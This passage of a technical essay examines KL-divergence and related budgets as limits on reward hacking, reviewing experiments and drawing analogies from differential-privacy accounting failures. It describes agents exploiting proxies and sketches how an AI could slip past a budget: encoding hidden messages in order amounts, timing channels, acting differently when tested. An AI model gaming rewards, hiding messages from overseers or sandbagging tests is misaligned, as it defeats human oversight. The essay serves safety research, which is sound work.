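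Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agents are further from human teachers than from Mixtral. If people do something in fewer than 1 in 22,000 conversations, a policy that always does it is more than 10 nats from human behavior. They doubt that even 1 in 22,000 conversations in the training data includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". The argument is weaker for the 10-nat agents, which were only partly silent. By our calculation, a policy that is silent in half of its conversations is more than 10 nats from human behavior only if people are silent in fewer than about 1 in 2 billion conversations.

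Cohen and colleagues tested only KL budgets, and a cap on max-divergence might have worked much better. Suppose Mixtral would produce a fully silent conversation about once in 485 million conversations. Making silence certain would then take 20 nats. A 10-nat KL budget would allow silence in up to 53 percent of conversations, while a 10-nat cap on max-divergence would allow it in at most 1 in 22,000.

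The experiment supports part of their theorem on learned reference policies, because the agents amplified a simple behaviour to which Mixtral gave some probability. It doesn't test the claim that the policies with the highest reward tend to be simple. Silence happens to be both simple and rewarding here, but it isn't simple because it's rewarding. Cohen and colleagues also say the models were too weak to test the theorem directly. The worst outcome available was a condescending teacher, so the experiment can't show how well a budget limits a rare disaster.

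### Equal divergence, different amounts of optimization

In differential privacy, an ε of 1 limits what an observer can learn by the same factor whichever mechanism the curator uses. A budget in nats lacks this consistency. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the same number of nats can mean noticeably different amounts of optimization, depending on the method that produced the policy.

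Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, like the earlier hard cap with three draws. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself.

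With both methods, true reward rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the change in true reward with

best-of-n: d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. It follows from these formulas that best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. The best-of-n formula also passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose it using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

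Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise true reward and to overoptimize. A budget set where true reward peaks for best-of-n would therefore stop reinforcement learning too early, and one set where it peaks for reinforcement learning would take best-of-n well past its peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without optimization, and a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. The two methods look more alike at the same proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

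Policies with equal KL divergence from the reference policy can also differ in their worst cases. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats and can make an answer at most 1,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. An answer that the reference policy gives once in a million times would appear at most once in 1,000. Another policy with the same KL divergence could give that answer 48 percent of the time. We calculated these figures because Gao and colleagues measured average reward, not how often rare answers appear.

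The quality of the proxy affected the results more clearly than the size of the policy did. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence, though these were the only two sizes tested. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly improved on chance. This fits the proposal by Aouad and colleagues that the budget should depend on how much comparison data supports the proxy.

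It also suggests that a budget could safely restart when developers collect new human judgements during training and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to k such rounds by assuming that α and β stay the same and that d adds up across rounds. We calculate from the extended formula that two rounds would double the highest gain in true reward and allow four times the KL divergence before the peak. Gao and colleagues didn't test the extended formula, and they expect it to break down with too many rounds. The restart would also protect only against errors that the new judgements correct.

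Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but made no measurable difference to the true reward. They caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds more widely, the true reward depends on how far the policy ends up from its reference, whether a penalty or early stopping keeps it there.

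*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of true reward, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Models with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as answer length. The silent teacher is consistent with this, since silence is about the simplest strategy available. A tight budget may therefore do more to favour simple exploits than to prevent exploits in general.

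None of these experiments compares the policy with what people want. Gao and colleagues use a large reward model in place of human judges and treat it as correct by definition, so their experiments don't measure its errors, whether or not human judges would make the same ones. They also expect that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that the formulas may fail for systems that can.

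### Testing reward models for heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL budget can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, so they also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They tested a small reward model based on the language model Pythia and a medium-sized one called Starling. The inputs were 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and, for Starling, 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 2.

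Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama 2's texts were both close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama 2 results, because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than one that picks tokens at random.

Sampling would probably miss a very rare text with an enormous score, so Kwa and colleagues also ran a search algorithm that repeatedly changes a text's tokens to raise its score. The best text it found is the one in the earlier 13.35-nat example, where a policy produces that text 1 percent of the time and otherwise copies Llama 2. That policy's average reward would be only 0.026 higher than Llama 2's. Kwa and colleagues expect a far larger gain from a quantilizer, which could use the same 13.35 nats to sample from the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama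 2's texts.

This is reassuring about one route to failure, but the search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts. Kwa and colleagues also measured the reward as a whole, not its errors, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

Two other tests used artificial errors. The first added random errors to random true utilities and took the best of n, for n up to 65,536. With normally distributed errors, true utility kept rising. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose and then declined. In five of six combinations, the decline began at an n of around 100 or 1,000. With extremely heavy-tailed errors, true utility never rose significantly. Best-of-n has a max-divergence of at most ln n, so in those five combinations true utility began to decline while the policies were within a hard cap of about 5 to 7 nats.

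In the second test, Kwa and colleagues trained a language model with a reward that included a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The training software adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later, its answers repeated the word a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Because 0.5 nats was a target and not a hard limit, the test doesn't show that a policy held strictly to it would do the same. Kwa and colleagues add that limiting the size of the rewards would have prevented the failure.

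### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the proxy reward leaves out something important. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewards a car for being far to the right, but the real aim is to reach the finish line quickly. In Hopper, the proxy rewards a simulated robot for leaning forward rather than for moving forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the ordinary score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

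The reference policy came from recordings of people playing. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded games by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q. He compared these quantilizers with networks that imitated all the recordings and with reinforcement-learning agents that maximized the proxy.

In all three games, the maximizers exploited the proxy and did badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers beat them. Only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in Hopper did substantially better than plain imitation. Larger values of q made little difference there, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines therefore holds only against the maximizers.

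The amount of data may explain part of this pattern. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer imitates about 38 of the 3,835 recordings for Hopper, 9 of the 901 for Mountain Car and 4 of the 380 for Video Pinball. A network trained on four games may do things that no player did, and then the probability it gives an action is not guaranteed to be at most 1/q times the players' probability. Carey acknowledges that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer and that the ones tested are approximations.

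The theory also wrongly predicted where quantilizers would do best. Of the three games, only Video Pinball gives them a guarantee, because trapping the ball can only lower the true reward relative to the proxy, but they did best in Hopper. The tests show that imitating good recordings can be safer than maximizing a bad proxy. With five training runs for each setting and no catastrophic outcome in any game, they hardly test the cap on the log-ratio.

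### Comparing penalties in simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and chi-squared penalties in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the proxy reward for self-driving cars is the average speed of all vehicles, while the true reward depends on total commuting time. An agent trained without a penalty blocks the slip roads so that motorway traffic flows freely, and the cars behind it wait indefinitely. In a diabetes simulator, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. In a pandemic simulator, it omits the political consequences of restrictions. In the fourth environment, a robot that waters tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler, where every plant appears to be watered. The fifth is a chatbot, which uses a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

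The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better. The penalties apply either to action probabilities or to occupancy measures, and the two kinds of penalty are equivalent for the chatbot.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
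| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse that happened without one. Whether a penalty used KL or chi-squared usually mattered less than whether it compared actions or occupancy. In the diabetes simulator, switching from actions to occupancy under KL gained about 25,000 points, and then switching from KL to chi-squared gained another 1,300. The exception was the tomato robot, where the chi-squared penalty on occupancy did much better than the KL penalty. For the chatbot, the advantage of chi-squared was 0.13, but the standard deviation across the KL runs was 0.27, so five runs are too few to tell which is better. In a version of the test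 that compared only the situations reached, KL beat chi-squared in the pandemic simulator.

The diabetes result shows how small departures can build up. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The penalty on actions doesn't capture this, partly because it is a weighted average over steps, not a total. A cap on the total might have caught the problem without requiring a measure of occupancy, but Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test one.

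For each kind of penalty, the table uses the coefficient that performed best on the true reward, which designers can't normally see. Laidlaw and colleagues report that penalties based on chi-squared divergence or occupancy worked over a wider range of coefficients, which may matter more in practice than a higher best score.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that policies trained with a divergence penalty come close to the best true reward only if the reference policy or the proxy reward is already good enough, and that a weak penalty lets the policy exploit the proxy again.

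These environments are more varied than a single chatbot test, but their true rewards are still formulas or models specified in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues found that even the larger reward model was exploitable when they optimized against it hard enough. The scores are also averages over ordinary failures, so they can't confirm the theoretical advantage of chi-squared divergence for a one-in-a-million disaster.

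### Whether developers still use KL penalties

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with KL regularization towards a reference policy. The technique is still common. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) calls it the most common way to reduce reward hacking in RLHF, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a typical part of RLHF.

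But the penalty is no longer universal. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work omits it, citing the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo. The training method GRPO originally included the penalty, so developers who leave it out are changing the original method.

One reason to drop the penalty is performance. *iADD* (2026) reports that adding a KL penalty made an image generator more resistant to reward hacking. However, the version with the penalty performed worse than the new training method without it when compared at equal reward or equal image diversity. As with the language models, the test measured a trade-off in average quality, not protection against rare harm.

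*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the coefficient is zero, the training objective doesn't include the original model. Some training algorithms still limit how far each update can move the policy. PPO, which Gao and colleagues used, discourages large departures from a recent version of the policy. This slows the policy's movement away from the original model but doesn't limit how far it can move in total.

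Adding up the divergences of individual updates doesn't give the total divergence either. The chain rule adds up divergences over many decisions when the same two policies are compared throughout, but each update is measured from a different starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. At that rate, if the first update moves the policy by 0.01 nats, ten updates move it by about 1 nat, while adding up ten updates of 0.01 nats would give only 0.1. A limit on each update therefore restarts the budget at every step, with a new reference policy.

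Some recent training methods treat KL divergence as a budget. *ARES* (2025), which trains models to reason about text and images, sets a target for the average divergence from the reference model and adjusts the penalty to meet it. The target is meant to control how much the model reasons before it answers. Because it is an average over prompts, it doesn't limit the total divergence across answers.

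## Case reports: how privacy accounting failed in deployed systems

Differential privacy has been in use long enough for researchers to learn how it fails in practice. In the cases below, the theorems were sound, but either the software released information that nobody had counted against the privacy budget, or the curator set the budget too high to protect people much. The curators were trying to provide the guarantee, whereas an AI system under an optimization budget could gain by finding such gaps.

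### Running time, stored notes and refusals

PINQ and Airavat are research systems that let outside analysts run their own programs on private data. Each system deducts a query's privacy loss from a budget and adds noise to the answer, on the assumption that the analyst sees only that answer. *Differential Privacy Under Fire* (Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, 2011) showed that the analyst can also learn about the data from how the system behaves.

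Suppose a film company lets an analyst query its records. Her program always returns zero, but it takes an hour if a certain customer has watched adult films and less than a second otherwise. The answer is the same for every database, so it looks harmless, but the running time reveals with certainty whether the customer has watched such films.

PINQ had two further leaks. A program could save information while processing one record and read it while processing the rest. One person's record could then change the answer by thousands, although PINQ added only enough noise to hide a change of 1. PINQ also calculated how much privacy budget a query used while the query ran, so a program could be written to use extra budget only if it found a particular record. The remaining budget then showed whether that record was in the data.

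Airavat set the amount of privacy budget a query would use in advance, which closed the second of these leaks. It also rejected any query whose program tried to store notes. But whether a program tried to do so could depend on the data, so a rejection could reveal something about the data.

Haeberlen and colleagues built a system called Fuzz to close all these leaks. Its programming language has no way to carry information from one record to the next, and it calculates how much of the privacy budget a query will use before the query runs. Fuzz takes exactly the same time to process every record. If a program finishes a record early, Fuzz waits, and if it runs over, Fuzz substitutes a default value for that record and moves on. The total time then depends only on the size of the database, which Fuzz treats as public. Queries take longer as a result.

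An outside sampler for an AI system could similarly release actions at fixed intervals and, whenever the system was late with its probabilities, draw from the reference policy, which uses none of the budget. However, Fuzz protects only against an analyst at the other end of a network. Haeberlen and colleagues consider leaks essentially impossible to eliminate if the analyst can run other programs on the same machine and measure processor use or disk activity. The sampler's operator would therefore need to keep other programs from observing the AI system on the machine where it runs.

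Small leaks do less damage to an optimization budget than to privacy. One bit can reveal whether a customer watched adult films, so slowing the leak doesn't restore differential privacy. An uncounted bit that the reference policy would set at random adds at most 0.69 nats to an optimizer's total.

### Rounding in computer arithmetic

Fuzz also had a leak, in the arithmetic that generates its noise. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) found the same leak in all four general-purpose privacy systems then publicly available, including PINQ and Airavat.

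The proof for Laplace noise assumes that the noise can take any real value. Computers typically store such numbers to about 16 significant digits, and the textbook method of generating Laplace noise skips many of the values that the computer could store. Which published results are skipped depends on the true count. In the sickle cell example, some results are possible if the true count is 100 but impossible if it is 99, so a single published result can prove that Mr. X is in the database, which makes the privacy loss for that result infinite.

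Adding more noise doesn't prevent the leak. With ε at one in a million, a single answer should tell the analyst practically nothing, but Mironov found that it rules out one of two neighbouring databases almost 40 percent of the time. He recovered all 18,000 records of a test database from PINQ with fewer than 1,000 queries, while the recorded privacy loss stayed below one in a million. The standard method of adding noise caused the leak, so no one had to write malicious code.

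Rounding the noise before adding it doesn't work either, because the last digits of the true answer remain visible in the result. Mironov's repair, the snapping mechanism, adds the noise first and then rounds the result to a coarse grid that is the same for every database. For a count with noise of scale λ, the rounding changes the answer by less than λ. If the published answers can't exceed a million, the privacy parameter rises by only about two parts in a billion.

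Later software adopted this repair and others. The open-source library diffprivlib, for instance, includes the snapping mechanism. Another repair avoids the rounding problem by using noise that takes only whole-number values. But *Are We There Yet?* (2021) showed that this repair had reopened the timing leak, because the time a computer takes to draw such noise can reveal information.

Ordinary database software can leak too. *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* describes using a budget below ε = 1 to recover millions of values from Chorus, Uber's open-source privacy system. Standard databases take shortcuts to run queries faster, and these shortcuts made running times and error messages depend on the data. *Robustness and testing* recommends simple, modular designs and code reviews, because fixing the known faults in a program doesn't show that it has no others.

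The sampler for a trading system could have a flaw like the one Mironov found. Suppose it rounds each order to the nearest pound when it calculates the log-ratio, but sends the exact amount to the exchange. The log-ratio then leaves out the pence. They would hardly affect prices, but another copy of the system could read them as one of 100 possible messages, carrying up to 4.6 nats per order. As in Mironov's repair, the sampler should round the order itself and send only the rounded amount.

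### Apple's daily budget

A system can correctly count the privacy loss from every release and still protect people poorly if its budget keeps renewing. In 2016, Apple announced it would use local differential privacy to collect data such as which emoji people type. Apple didn't publish its values of ε, but *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) worked them out from the software. The table shows what version 10.12.3 allowed for the four kinds of data Apple had first announced.

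| Data | ε per item | Items per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 16 |

Macs didn't yet collect links into apps, so their actual maximum privacy loss was 6 a day. The iPhone software did collect them but allowed only one new word a day, so its maximum was 14 a day. Any unused allowance rolled over to later days, and Tang and colleagues concluded that the total loss over a device's lifetime might have no limit. Under basic composition, 6 a day adds up to more than 2,000 in a year.

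Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, gave Wired an example of what ε = 14 per day could mean. Suppose someone has a one-in-a-million medical condition, and her phone reports it every day. One report can multiply an observer's odds that she has it by e^14, or about 1.2 million, to roughly even. A second report can make the observer almost certain.

According to Wired, Apple disputed these values of ε and pointed out that users had opted in. It said the researchers had added together the values for kinds of data that it never linked, and that it discarded identifiers such as IP addresses. Korolova replied that differential privacy is supposed to hold even if the company behaves as badly as possible, and that Apple could change its other safeguards without telling anyone. Those safeguards may well have made the practical risk much smaller than the totals suggest, but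 they depend on trusting Apple, which local differential privacy is meant to make unnecessary.

Apple has since published some of its settings. A version of Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* archived in February 2022 gives an ε of 4 per report for most features and 2 for health data, with one or two reports a day for each feature. If those limits apply separately, we calculate a total ε of 38 a day. Apple kept the data for up to 18 months, and the document doesn't mention a lifetime limit. Another edition gives an ε of 8 for a Safari feature that has 4 in the archived version, so the current total is unclear. Access Now observed that Apple's account didn't refute the finding that privacy loss is unbounded in the long run. Apple has also extended differential privacy to Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features.

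A lifetime limit on privacy loss is possible in practice. According to Google's own analysis, reported by Wired, its system for the Chrome browser had an ε of 2 for each item and a lifetime limit of 8 or 9 per user. The browser can randomize an answer once and then reuse it, so repeated reports reveal little more. This resembles a system that makes one optimized choice at the start and imitates the chosen trader from then on.

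A developer who gives every run of an AI system its own budget assumes, much as Apple did, that nobody will combine the parts. PINQ, Airavat and Fuzz avoid this assumption by attaching the budget to the database instead of to each analyst, in case analysts collude. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages during a test, so developers can't assume that separate runs are independent.

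### The 2020 US census

Before 2020, the US Census Bureau used data swapping, which exchanges details between people's records (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2025, *Overview and Fundamental Techniques*). For the 2020 redistricting data, it switched to differential privacy with a total ε of 19.61. It allocated 17.14 of this to data about people and 2.47 to data about housing, with a δ of one in 10 billion.

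At an ε of 17.14, one person's record can make a published result about 28 million times as likely. Sarwate and colleagues give an inequality that converts ε into error rates for an attacker trying to tell two neighbouring datasets apart. If both kinds of error are equally common, the attacker must be wrong at least 47.5 percent of the time when ε is 0.1, but could be wrong as rarely as once in 28 million times when ε is 17.14. The worst-case bound alone therefore guarantees very little privacy at the higher value.

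The actual protection is better than you would expect from an ε of 17.14, because ε is a poor summary of the Bureau's noise. The Bureau accounted for privacy loss with Rényi divergences. Its setting for data about people limits the divergence of every order α to 2.56α, so the average privacy loss is at most 2.56 nats.

The choice of measure would matter just as much for an optimization budget with these settings. Suppose again that the reference policy causes a disaster one time in a million. A cap of 17.14 on the log-ratio wouldn't limit the disaster at all, since it would let the probability grow by a factor of 28 million, which is more than enough to reach 1. A KL budget of 2.56 nats would allow the disaster 22 percent of the time. The full set of Rényi limits is stricter than either, because designers can use whichever order gives the lowest bound. By our calculation, the best order is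 about 2.3, which holds the probability to 1.1 percent, still about 11,000 times the reference probability.

The Census Bureau used a total ε of 12.2 for test data in April 2021, then raised it after data users asked for more accuracy. Developers would face similar pressure to raise an optimization budget if it made their system less useful. The Bureau also published some figures without noise, including the total population of each state, and the privacy budget doesn't cover these. An optimization budget would have the same kind of gap if it exempted some of an AI system's actions.

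### Audits of actual leakage

A large ε is a poor guide to how much a system leaks, so researchers also try to measure leakage directly. An auditor runs the system many times on two neighbouring datasets and tries to tell from each output which dataset produced it. The auditor can then apply the inequality from Sarwate and colleagues in reverse to show that, if the error rates are low, ε must be at least a certain size.

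*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr et al., 2022) audited the open-source code for a machine-learning method whose developers claimed an ε of 0.21. The audit showed that the true value was at least 2.79, so the code provided weaker privacy than they claimed.

Attacks can also show whether a large ε matters in practice. *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed*, Brogan's article for Imperial College London, describes a study in which Gadotti and colleagues tested Apple's mechanism by combining several noisy reports from the same user. They found that the combined reports could reveal a person's preferred emoji skin tone and political leanings. The attack works best on people with strong, consistent preferences, so an average over all users could hide the greater risk to them.

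An audit that finds little leakage is much weaker evidence. It covers only the attacks and datasets that the auditor tried, and the number of runs limits how much leakage it can detect. Suppose an auditor runs a system 1,000 times on each of two datasets and always guesses correctly which one it used. We calculate that she can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that ε is at least 5.6, even if the system has no privacy. To demonstrate an ε of 17.14, she would need about 100 million runs on each dataset. An organization that defends a large ε by pointing to low measured leakage is therefore relying on evidence about typical cases, like a developer who estimates KL divergence from samples.

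Such evidence would be even weaker for an AI system, because a system that can recognize a test may behave differently during one, while a noise generator works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The gaps in PINQ and Fuzz also stayed harmless until a person went looking for them. Training an AI system can find such gaps without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever raises the proxy reward, including effects that the budget doesn't count.
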